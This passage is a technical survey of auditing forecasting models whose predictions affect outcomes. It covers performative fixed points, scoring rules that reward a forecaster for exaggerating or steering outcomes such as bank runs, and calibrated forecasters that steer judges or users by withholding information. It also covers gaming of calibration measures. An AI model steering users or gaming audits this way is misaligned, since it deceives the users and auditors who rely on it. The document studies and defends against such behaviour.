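The subtraction removes the amount that chance adds to the squared gap, which makes the estimate unbiased whenever n is at least 2. The overall score averages this estimate over all cases. The honest and dishonest forecasters now both expect a score of zero, so the dishonest one neither gains nor loses by lying. If the hospital gave a random 10 percent of patients the drug with the lower forecast, the lie would add 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.009 to the dishonest forecaster's expected error, while the honest forecaster's would still be zero.

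Taking every action some of the time also ends the retraining cycle. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, per-action forecasts fitted once are correct and stay correct after deployment, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

### Decisions without a perfect model

Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, drop that last assumption. They consider decisions that affect what happens to a person but not the person's characteristics. For example, if a school's early warning system leads to extra help for a pupil, the pupil may become more likely to graduate, but their past test scores stay the same. Their setting excludes people who change their characteristics to influence the model.

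An example adapted from theirs shows why an ordinary model can fail even with ideal data. There are two equally common kinds of pupil and two support programs, each suited to one kind. A pupil has a 70 percent chance of graduating in the right program and a 30 percent chance in the wrong one. If the school assigns programs at random, half of each kind of pupil graduates, and so do half of the pupils in each program. A logistic regression with separate terms for the kind of pupil and the program, but no interaction term, therefore forecasts 0.5 for everyone, which doesn't help the school choose a program for each pupil.

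Instead of requiring the model to match every true probability, Kim and Perdomo require it to predict losses accurately for certain decision rules. They extend omniprediction, which compares users with a class of benchmark rules, to decisions that affect the outcome. As before, there are two conditions:

- For each user's loss, the predicted and actual losses must agree when the user follows the model's recommendations. This is decision calibration for per-action forecasts.
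- The predicted and actual losses must also agree for every benchmark rule.

If both conditions hold to within ε, the same argument as before shows that the loss from following the model is at most 2ε higher than the loss from the best benchmark rule. Each condition contributes up to ε.

The logistic regression fails the second condition if the benchmark includes the rule "give each pupil the program that suits them". It predicts that half of the pupils will graduate under this rule, but 70 percent do. Kim and Perdomo's algorithm searches for such a failure, corrects the forecasts, and repeats these steps on the order of 1/ε² times. The finished model's forecasts may still be far from the true probabilities, but they are accurate enough for these decisions.

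One model can also serve users with conflicting aims. Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting, where the user wants accurate predictions, from steering, where the user wants a particular outcome. A school that wants more students to graduate and a researcher who wants graduation outcomes that are easy to predict could use the same forecasts of what would happen under each action and choose different actions.

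### What data the repair needs

Kim and Perdomo's algorithm learns from data on people who were randomly assigned an action. Random assignment also lets an auditor check all four averages. For example, a hospital could treat a random half of 1,000 patients regardless of what the model recommends.

| Model recommends | Patient received | Patients | Average forecast for that action | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
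| Treatment | Treatment | 200 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Treatment | No treatment | 200 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| No treatment | Treatment | 300 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| No treatment | No treatment | 300 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Every forecast is within sampling error of the observed frequency. If sepsis carries a loss of 10 and treatment a loss of 2, the patients recommended for treatment have an average loss of 4.1 with it and 5.8 without it. The other patients have an average loss of 2.7 with treatment and 1.3 without it, so the recommendations are right for both groups.

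No hospital would leave 200 patients untreated at a 60 percent risk of sepsis just to audit a model. But a hospital could depart from the recommendation at random, with a small, known probability, and give those cases more weight. Boeken and colleagues discuss a scoring method by Chen and colleagues (2011) that divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so an untreated patient who had a 5 percent chance of going untreated counts 20 times. At that rate, only about 50 of 1,000 patients recommended for treatment would go untreated, and the 95 percent interval for the frequency of sepsis among them would be about ±14 percentage points. Random assignment is easier to justify when doctors don't know which of two treatments is better.

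A less intrusive option is for the hospital to run the model without showing doctors the forecasts, and record how often patients develop sepsis under usual care. This prevents the forecast from changing the outcome, but it doesn't show what would happen under each action, because doctors still choose whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers see the forecasts and others don't. Comparing the two groups' average outcomes shows whether using the model helps patients, which is what the hospital most wants to know. However, a model could help overall even if some of its forecasts for specific actions were wrong.

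Otherwise the auditor has to rely on ordinary records and state a causal assumption openly. The usual assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded facts, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. The example of the doctor who checked for mottled skin shows how large the error can be when this assumption is false. Suppose treatment lowers the risk of sepsis from 0.8 to 0.4 for patients with mottled skin and from 0.4 to almost zero for the rest. The two groups are the same size, so the average risk falls from 0.6 to 0.2, as in the first example. If she treats only the patients with mottled skin, about 40 percent of both the treated and the untreated patients develop sepsis. An auditor without data on skin would conclude that treatment has no effect.

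*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, because their outcomes could reveal a self-fulfilling prophecy. But doctors probably persisted because they saw some reason for hope, so this comparison needs the same assumption.

### Testing whether forecasts change outcomes

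An auditor may not know whether any of this is necessary. In *Actions Have Consequences* (July 2026), Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test, run before deployment, for whether predictions change outcomes. The auditor assigns each case a yes or no prediction by coin flip, waits for the outcomes, and compares the two groups with a standard significance test. The predictions have to be random because a good model's yes and no groups would have different outcomes even if nobody acted on the predictions.

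Let α₀ and α₁ be the event's frequencies after a prediction of no and of yes. At the 5 percent significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

If the prediction alone determined treatment in the sepsis example, the frequencies would be 0.6 and 0.2, and 12 patients per group would be enough. If treatment lowered the frequency only from 0.10 to 0.09, the test would need about 6,600 patients per group. At these sizes, the average result would just reach significance, so the test would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take roughly twice as many patients.

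Gower-Winter and Krempl checked their formulas with simulations, some of which added artificial effects to six ordinary datasets. When effects were large, 10 cases per group were often enough, but when the two frequencies were nearly equal, even 10,000 were too few. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations that cannot be distinguished with a given sample.

Their only test on real effects used data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000. In the women's data, the test gave false alarms at most about 5 percent of the time. These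 results show that the statistics work, but an item's position on a page is not really a forecast. A hospital using the method would also have to show its doctors made-up predictions.

The basic test can also miss effects that cancel out. If the school's predictions determined which program each pupil entered, assigning the predictions at random would produce a 50 percent graduation rate in both groups, even though the choice of program changes every pupil's chances by 40 percentage points. A hospital that finds no overall difference should therefore compare the two groups within each kind of patient before relying on an unadjusted audit.

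## Forecasts that make themselves come true

The intensive-care forecast of 0.9 came true because doctors acted on it, and a forecast of 0.5 would have come true as well. Public forecasts can come true in the same way when thousands of people act on them at once. If a newspaper reports that a bank run is likely, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one. If it reports that a run is unlikely, they may leave their money in the bank, and either report would then look accurate.

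### The fixed-point argument

Economists first worried that publishing a forecast could make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this worry to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, in which he argued that it makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the opposite case, self-fulfilling prophecies. Two papers in 1954 then examined whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and still be right, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on market prices.

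*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) uses the equation p = R(P) to describe how a published forecast can affect the outcome. P is the forecast, p is what happens, and R describes how people react. A forecast is correct if R(P) = P.

For a probability, we can picture this as a square graph with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. If the reaction R is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. This is because it starts on or above the diagonal, since a probability can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, since a probability can't be above 1. Each meeting point is a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after publication.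 Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

The argument requires an unbroken curve. If the curve jumps down across the diagonal, there may be no fixed point, as with the doctor who treated every patient above a sharp threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera adds that the forecaster may never find a fixed point that does exist, because finding it requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast.

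There can also be several fixed points. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. The more drivers expect a jam on a road, the fewer take it, so the curve slopes down and can meet the diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so their curve slopes up and may meet the diagonal many times. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run example with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

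### Two correct forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of a bank run, and the run has probability 0.2 if the forecast is below one half and 0.95 otherwise. A forecast of 0.2 or 0.95 would be correct if published. Either one would have zero ECE and CDL and be decision calibrated for every user. An auditor with records from only one of the forecasts would have no evidence that the other was possible.

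A correct forecast p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the forecast of 0.2 and 0.0475 for the forecast of 0.95. Their expected log scores are 0.50 and 0.20. Lower is better for both scores, so a forecaster trained to get the best score would publish 0.95 and cause the run.

The 0.95 forecast scores better because a run is then almost certain, which makes the outcome easy to predict. If the lower fixed point had been 0.02, its Brier score would have been 0.0196, and the same training would have made a run unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are several fixed points, one that lies between two others never scores best under a strictly proper rule (one that only a true report can maximize when forecasts don't affect outcomes). In their bank-run example, 0.6 would never score better than both 0.1 and 0.9.

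The no-swap guarantee doesn't help the depositors. At a forecast of 0.95, each depositor does best to withdraw, and one person's withdrawal has almost no effect on the bank, so none of them has any swap regret. But they would all have been better off if the newspaper had published 0.2. Swap regret is calculated with everyone else's behavior held fixed, so it leaves out the harm from a forecast that changes everyone's behavior at once.

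### Stability and optimality

In research on performative prediction, a forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed the original. It is performatively optimal if it scores best when we judge each forecast by the outcomes it would itself have produced. In the example, 0.2 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. A calibration audit therefore tests stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to check because it depends on what would have happened under every other model, whereas stability depends only on the data a model produces once people use it. They note that in general neither property implies the other.

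### Calibrated, with the worst possible accuracy

The 1954 papers showed that a correct forecast exists but not how to find one. Perdomo gives an efficient method that works even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. It uses online algorithms designed for an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and a public that reacts to forecasts can't be harder to handle than such an adversary.

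One such algorithm, K29, considers every possible forecast for the next person. For each candidate, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to people who resemble the next person and received forecasts close to the candidate. A positive total means those forecasts were too low, and a negative total means they were too high. K29 chooses a candidate whose total is zero or, if there isn't one, forecasts 0 or 1. After n people, the finished forecaster picks one of the n earlier prediction rules at random for each new person.

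The auditor checks the result with a list of tests. Each test is a function c that gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, and the forecaster passes the test if the average of c × (y − p) is close to zero. For a list of 100 tests, Perdomo's bound on this average is about 0.21 after 10,000 people and 0.021 after a million, with 95 percent confidence.

However, Perdomo also shows that such a forecaster can be as inaccurate as possible. In the construction, the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is correct. But suppose the forecaster says 0.5 half of the time and 0.5 + α the other half, where α is tiny. The first forecast is too low by 0.01 and the second is too high by 0.01, so the average of c × (y − p) is

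0.005 × [c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)].

If c is continuous, this shrinks to zero with α, and the forecaster passes. The event's probability is now near 0.5, so the expected Brier score is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can get here. A forecast of 0 would have made the event's probability 0.01, for an expected score of 0.01, and a forecast of 1 would have done equally well.

The condition that c is continuous matters a great deal for decision calibration. The test for a user who acts above one half gives weight 1 to forecasts above 0.5 and weight 0 to the rest. It jumps between the two forecasts, so the average stays at −0.005 however small α is. Among the cases where this user acts, the forecasts are too high by 0.01. (Perdomo's introduction states the result for all bounded tests, but the theorem covers only those that are continuous in the forecast, and this threshold test shows why.)

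An error of 0.01 is harmless, but the argument doesn't guarantee that the error stays that small. In the earlier sepsis example, a forecaster who mixed 0.40 and 0.41 was wrong by about 0.2 for both treated and untreated patients, yet would nearly pass every test that changes only slightly between those two numbers. So Perdomo's result doesn't contradict the proof that no forecast could pass in that example. The 1954 argument requires people's reactions to be continuous. Perdomo's allows reactions to jump but requires continuous tests, because K29 is guaranteed to find a total of zero only if the total varies continuously with the candidate forecast. The result therefore protects users who respond gradually, but not those with a sharp threshold.

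The finding about accuracy doesn't depend on this gap. If the event's probability is instead 0.5 + 0.98 × (p − 0.5), a constant forecast of 0.5 is exactly correct and passes every test, including the test at every action threshold. It still scores 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 score 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should both match outcomes and steer them. That makes sense if people care about the outcome and the developer builds their preference into the score. The Brier score contains no such preference, so it gives the same 0.01 to a forecast that makes a bank run almost certain as to one that makes it almost impossible.

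### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

The best-scoring forecast is not always correct, and Oesterheld and colleagues study when a proper scoring rule leads to correct forecasts. They consider a forecaster that knows how its forecast will affect the outcome and reports whatever gets the best expected score. They call a report honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

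For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, we can work out the result directly. Let f(p) be the event's probability after a forecast of p, and let f′(p) be the slope of that curve. When the forecast rises slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term is the effect of moving the forecast toward or away from the truth. The second is the effect of moving the truth. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, the rate there must be zero, so

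p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

The error is the slope multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half, so an honest forecast can be best only if the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly one half. In the example with 0.2 and 0.95, the best forecast was honest because the curve is flat on both sides of the jump. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that for any strictly proper rule, there is a curve whose only fixed point doesn't have the best score. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the best forecast for a randomly drawn smooth curve is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of 0 and 1.

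Suppose the only fixed point is 0.7 and the slope is 0.2, so raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the event's probability by two. The forecast with the best expected score is then 0.767, which makes the real probability 0.713. The forecaster exaggerates by about five percentage points to improve its expected score from 0.210 to 0.207. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, the honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.09. The best expected score, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run with certainty, which makes its real probability 0.946.

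The same equation limits the error to half the steepest slope. For the log score, the limit calculated by Oesterheld and colleagues comes to about 0.22 times that slope. They also show that for yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. Their rule makes the penalty for a wrong forecast grow exponentially with the forecast. Keeping the error below 0.01 when the slope may be as high as 0.5 would require penalizing a small misreport about 22,000 times as heavily at 0.7 as at 0.5. A model trained this way might learn little about probabilities near one half. The researchers prove that every rule with such a tight limit has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

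One simulation estimated how large the errors might be. It generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, and found the best forecast under the Brier score for the 948 cases where the calculation finished in time. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps over the five outcomes.) The errors were usually much smaller than the theoretical limit. These calculations assume an ideal forecaster that knows exactly how people will react, so they don't show that a trained model would learn to exaggerate.

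*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits. The remedy from Boeken and colleagues also works here, as long as some correct forecast exists. It scores only the squared gap between forecast and frequency, corrected for chance. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.95 both get an expected score of zero, so neither has an advantage, and exaggeration makes the score worse. But the correction needs at least two outcomes that followed the same forecast, and a newspaper writing about one bank has only one outcome.

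### What an audit can detect

A calibration audit can detect exaggeration. In the example with a slope of 0.2, about 280 cases would narrow the 95 percent interval to the size of the error, five percentage points. But the audit could not detect that a forecaster had chosen 0.95 over 0.2, however many cases it included, because either forecast would exactly match the resulting frequency of outcomes.

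To find out whether a forecast helped cause the outcome it predicted, the auditor needs outcomes from cases where people saw a different forecast or none. If the forecasts concern many separate towns or schools, the developer could withhold them from a few chosen at random. Giving a separate forecast for each action a user might take can help when the forecast affects the outcome only through that user's action, but a bank run depends on what thousands of people do. For a single public event, the auditor may only be able to examine how the developer trained the forecaster.

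### Training without the incentive

The developer can remove the incentive by dropping the second term of the rate above, the one for the forecast's effect on the event's probability. Ordinary supervised training already does this, because it treats each recorded outcome as a fixed number and moves the forecast toward it. On average this follows only the first term, which is zero only when the forecast equals the event's probability. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as putting a stop-gradient on the outcome, which means that training ignores any effect the forecast has on it. Reinforcement learning that tries different forecasts and repeats those that score well follows both terms, so it rewards changing the outcome.

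The incentive can return when the developer chooses between models. If one version forecasts 0.2 in some towns and another forecasts 0.95 in others, a developer who keeps the version with the better Brier score selects the one that causes bank runs, even though supervised training may have produced both. Comparing the versions by calibration error alone would avoid this, since both have an error of zero. Oesterheld and colleagues also caution that, on new cases, a model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

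Supervised training can still end at the worse fixed point. In the example, a forecaster that starts at 0.3 moves down to 0.2, and one that starts at 0.6 moves up to 0.95. If the probability of a run was 0.2 before anyone published forecasts, a model first trained on records from that time will start at 0.2 and stay there with further training.

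## Forecasters that steer users while passing the test

A forecaster can also steer people when its forecasts have no effect on the outcome. A defendant is guilty or innocent before the trial starts, whatever the forecast. But a forecaster can still steer the judge toward conviction by choosing how much of its knowledge to share, and a calibration audit will not catch this.

### The prosecutor's forecasts

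The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. In the paper, the prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct and must report the result honestly. We can replace the investigation with a forecaster that knows who is guilty and shares the prosecutor's aim.

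Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the forecaster reports everything it knows, the judge convicts those 30. The forecaster can raise the number of convictions to 60 by reporting 0.5 for the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and 0 for the other 40.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Convictions | Judge is right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the full truth | 1 for 30, 0 for 70 | 30 | 100% | 0 |
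| Steers the judge | 0.5 for 60, 0 for 40 | 60 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Gives the base rate | 0.3 for 100 | 0 | 70% | 0.21 |

The steering forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Half of the defendants with a forecast of 0.5 are guilty, and none of those with a forecast of 0 are. Its ECE and CDL are both zero, so it is decision calibrated for every possible user. Yet the judge convicts twice as many people as she would if she knew the truth, and she is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent. If the forecaster worried about that, it could report 0.51 and still get about 59 convictions.)

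The Brier score separates the three forecasters. The steering forecaster has no calibration error, so its entire score of 0.15 comes from failing to distinguish the guilty from the innocent among the 60. But an honest forecaster with weaker evidence could produce the same record, so an auditor can detect the withholding only by comparing the score with the best the forecaster could have achieved given what it knew, which here is 0.

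### How far calibration lets a forecaster go

Calibration does limit steering. Suppose the event has a base rate of b and the user acts at forecasts of t or higher. If a share s of cases get such a forecast, the average of all forecasts is at least s × t. Calibration makes that average equal to b, so s can be at most b/t. For the judge, the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent, which the steering forecaster reaches. A vendor might similarly profit from every intensive-care bed a hospital reserves. If 10 percent of patients develop sepsis and doctors reserve a bed at forecasts of 0.4 or higher, the vendor could use calibrated forecasts to get them to reserve beds for at most 25 percent of patients.

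Decision calibration for that user sets the same limit, so full calibration would not protect one user any better. As we saw earlier, averaging the forecasts that lead to the same action makes a decision calibrated forecaster fully calibrated without changing what the user does.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor cannot alter the result. Most people who read a forecast don't know how the forecaster chose it. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) replace this knowledge with a calibration test. The user follows each forecast as long as the past ones have been calibrated, and the forecaster is penalized whenever it fails the test. Passing gives the forecaster the credibility it needs to steer the user. Jain and Perchet prove that if the penalty is high enough and the outcomes follow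 a stable statistical pattern, an informed forecaster's best long-run payoff is the same as if it had publicly committed to a strategy in advance.

Jain and Perchet also work out exactly which forecasts can pass. The forecaster may blend true probabilities, but it can't make them sharper. Suppose each day's weather has an 80 percent chance of matching the day before, so honest forecasts of rain are always 80 or 20 percent. The forecaster could instead forecast 60 percent on two-thirds of the 80 percent days and one-third of the 20 percent days, and 40 percent on the rest. It would then rain on 60 percent of the days with the higher forecast. A forecaster that used 100 and 0 percent instead of 80 and 20 would fail, because it would rain on only 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 100.

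The paper's application is a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a good state. Its honest forecasts are either 95 or 5 percent. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but users who get vaguer ones spend longer on the platform looking for more information. For some values of these two benefits, the platform does best by forecasting 85 and 15 percent instead. To do this, on one day in nine it forecasts 15 percent when the honest forecast is 95, or 85 percent when the honest forecast is 5. The platform still passes every calibration test, but someone who invests whenever the forecast is above one half is right 85 percent of the time instead of 95, and the platform's expected Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.1275.

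Users can still be steered if they drop the test and learn from experience which action works best. Jain and Perchet prove that against a common class of learning algorithms, an informed forecaster can do at least as well as it could under the test, and sometimes better.

### Learning to steer from data

The forecasters described so far know the true probabilities. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer can use only past cases to train a model that steers users. The developer wants the forecaster that best serves its own aim, with decision calibration as a constraint. For every user and every action, the forecaster's bias, weighted by that action's share of cases, can be at most γ. The algorithm starts from a list of candidate models.

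1. Attach a small penalty to every possible bias, meaning forecasts that are too high or too low for a given user and action.
2. Choose the candidate with the best result for the developer on past cases, after subtracting the penalties.
3. Raise the penalties for the biases that this candidate shows, and lower the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The finished forecaster picks one of the chosen candidates at random for each new case.

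With enough data, every bias is at most γ + ε, and the developer's result is within ε of the best that the constraint allows. By the earlier bound, each user's swap regret is then also low. The number of cases required grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 160,000 for an ε of 0.05, before constants and a logarithmic factor. When there is only one user, the developer also does about as well as a rival that is limited to the same candidates but knows the full distribution of cases and outcomes. If all the candidates are poor, the developer can match this rival and still do poorly.

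Tang and colleagues give public-spirited examples. A government might forecast growing conditions in a way that leads farmers to plant a wider variety of crops, and an electricity company might forecast strain on the grid to encourage people to save energy. The second example fits the model badly, because saving energy would reduce the strain being forecast. But the algorithm works for any aim, including profit. A developer could choose a model for the sales it generates and still truthfully advertise it as decision calibrated, with almost no swap regret for its users.

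### What a tolerance for error adds

Every real audit tolerates some error, and even a small tolerance can let a developer steer users. Tang and colleagues describe an event that always has a probability of 0.5 and a user whose threshold for acting is also 0.5. Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 are both wrong by only 0.01, but one leads the user to always act and the other to never act, so the developer can choose what the user does. This user loses nothing, since acting and not acting are equally good at 0.5.

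The judge would lose by following the forecasts if an auditor accepted any forecaster with an ECE of at most ε, as in Feng and Tang (2025), *Persuasive Calibration*. The forecaster reports 0.5 for a share s of defendants, including all the guilty ones, and 0 for the rest. Its ECE is 0.5s − 0.3, so it passes with s as high as 0.6 + 2ε. With a tolerance of 0.05, the judge convicts 70 of the 100 defendants, of whom 40 are innocent. She is right in 60 percent of cases, 10 percentage points below what she would achieve by ignoring the forecasts. That shortfall is twice the ECE, the most that the earlier bound on regret allows. With a tolerance of 0.2, she convicts everyone.

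Feng and Tang study what the best steering forecaster looks like when its maker's payoff depends only on the forecast and the user's response to it. Its high forecasts can be too high and its low forecasts too low, but those in the middle are exactly right. They note that researchers have found similar errors in ordinary neural networks. Since nobody trained those networks to steer users, an auditor should not treat this pattern as a sign of steering.

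A larger tolerance never hurts the forecaster's maker, and it occasionally helps the user too. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, the user's expected utility is 0 under exact calibration and about 2.2 when the tolerance is 0.05. The larger tolerance makes it worthwhile for the forecaster to reveal some cases in which the event is certain, and in those cases the user has an action with very high utility. But at a tolerance of 0.025 the user is slightly worse off than under exact calibration, and above 0.05 the user's loss is unlimited.

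### What the user is still guaranteed

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, note that following exactly calibrated forecasts is never worse on average than relying on the base rate. Without calibration, a forecaster seeking convictions could report a probability of 1 for every defendant, and a judge who believed it would be right only 30 percent of the time. Even with blurred forecasts, the financial platform's users are right 85 percent of the time, up from 50 percent with no forecasts.

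But the guarantee covers only the user's own utility. The judge's utility is the same whether she acquits everyone or follows the steering forecaster, because following it replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. The 30 innocent people she convicts are worse off.

The guarantee also compares the forecasts with having no information, which may not be the real alternative. If the court would otherwise have hired an investigator who is right 90 percent of the time, relying on the steering forecaster makes the judge wrong in 20 more cases out of 100. Someone with her own information, like the doctor who checked for mottled skin, can end up worse off by following even an honest forecast.

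### Measures that reward misreporting

A forecaster with no stake in what users do may still misreport if its developer rewards a low calibration error. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if a forecaster that knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. They show why ECE is not truthful with an example in which the chance of rain repeats every three days, at 50%, then 0%, then 100%.

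Suppose the weather follows a three-day cycle in which the first day has a 50 percent chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50, 0 and 100 percent. Over 300 days, its expected calibration error (ECE) averages about 0.013, because the 100 uncertain days rarely split evenly between wet and dry. A strategic forecaster also says 50 percent on the first day. If that day is wet, it says 50 percent again on the second day, which it knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, it says 50 percent on the third day, which it knows will be wet. Exactly half of its 50 percent days are therefore wet, and its other forecasts are honest, so its ECE is zero. Anyone planning a picnic would still prefer the honest forecaster, whose expected Brier score is 0.083, compared with 0.167 for the strategic one (lower is better).

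Proper scoring rules are truthful, but they cannot replace a calibration measure, because even a forecaster that correctly gives every coin flip a 50% chance gets a poor score. Haghtalab and colleagues instead calculate smooth calibration error on a random half of the days and average over all the ways of choosing them. A strategic forecaster can no longer target the past errors it needs to cancel, so its error can be lower than an honest forecaster's by at most a constant factor.

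Their measure doesn't limit users' losses. Qiao and Zhao prove that any measure that limits every user's losses and stays low for honest forecasts of coin flips must sometimes give an honest forecaster a far larger error than a strategic one. This happens because users change their decisions at sharp thresholds. If each day's true probability varies a little at random, forecasts rarely fall exactly on a threshold, and most of the conflict between limiting losses and not penalizing honesty disappears. For this case they propose subsampled step calibration, which measures the largest total error among forecasts below any cutoff, again using random halves of the days.

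Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees each outcome before its next forecast, if the measure must also tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones in large samples. Suppose rain is a coin flip on each of the first 20 days and certain on the next 20. If the first 20 days are all dry, which has about a one-in-a-million chance, the honest forecasts of 50 percent look badly miscalibrated. A forecaster that keeps saying 50 percent through the rain will then have a perfect record, because it rained on half of the 40 days. By misreporting only in that situation, it gets a slightly lower expected error than an honest forecaster. (This example assumes that the measure ignores the order of the days, but the full proof does not.) The advantage can be tiny, however.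 When Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance from an existing measure and add a small multiple of the squared error, the most a forecaster can gain by misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows.

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful on an ordinary test set, where the forecaster makes all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) first show that older measures do badly in this setting, because replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In the earlier example, where true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, an honest forecaster's ECE on 10,000 cases is about 0.48, while one that always forecasts 0.5 gets about 0.004.

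Their own measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), splits the forecasts at a cutoff c:

ATB = average over c of (1/T²) × [ (Σ_{p < c} (p − y))² + (Σ_{p ≥ c} (p − y))² ],

where T is the number of cases and c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The expected value of each squared sum has two parts. One is the squared total gap between the forecasts and the true probabilities, which is zero for an honest forecaster. The other is the sum of the outcomes' variances. Added over the two bins, the variances come to the same total wherever the cutoff falls, so a forecaster gains nothing by regrouping its forecasts. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend the idea to forecasts with many possible outcomes. In their tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between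 the usual calibration error and model quality, while the truthful errors kept it the same.

But truthful measures barely help with the prosecutor. Lu and colleagues prove that among calibrated forecasters, a more informative one never has a larger expected error under a truthful measure. In principle this could expose withholding, but the differences vanish as the sample grows, because any calibration measure has to approach zero for every calibrated forecaster. A calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is exactly its expected Brier score divided by the number of cases, so an auditor might as well use the Brier score. With 1,000 randomly drawn defendants, the expected ATB is 0.00015 for the steering forecaster and 0 for the truthful one.

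### Checks for withheld information

The most direct check is to compare the forecaster's Brier score with that of a strong model built by someone with no stake in users' decisions. The financial platform would fail quickly, because an independent forecaster who had noticed that the market stays in the same state 95 percent of the time would beat it by 0.08 on average. After 100 days, the 95 percent interval for that gap would be about ±0.046. A gap doesn't prove intent, since the platform might just have a worse model. A vendor with data that nobody else can see could also steer users and still match the independent model's score.

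Another check, multicalibration, requires forecasts to be calibrated within groups that the auditor can identify. Suppose 50 of the 70 innocent defendants have an alibi that the court can confirm, and no guilty defendant has one. The steering forecaster gives 0.5 to about 21 of these 50, none of whom is guilty, so it fails. To pass, it has to report 0 for everyone with an alibi. Of the other 50 defendants, 30 are guilty, so it can report 0.6 for all of them and get 50 convictions. The judge is now right 80 percent of the time, up from 70. The forecaster thus has to disclose what can be learned from group membership, but it can still hide whatever else it knows. Feng and Tang leave open how far a forecaster could steer users under multicalibration.

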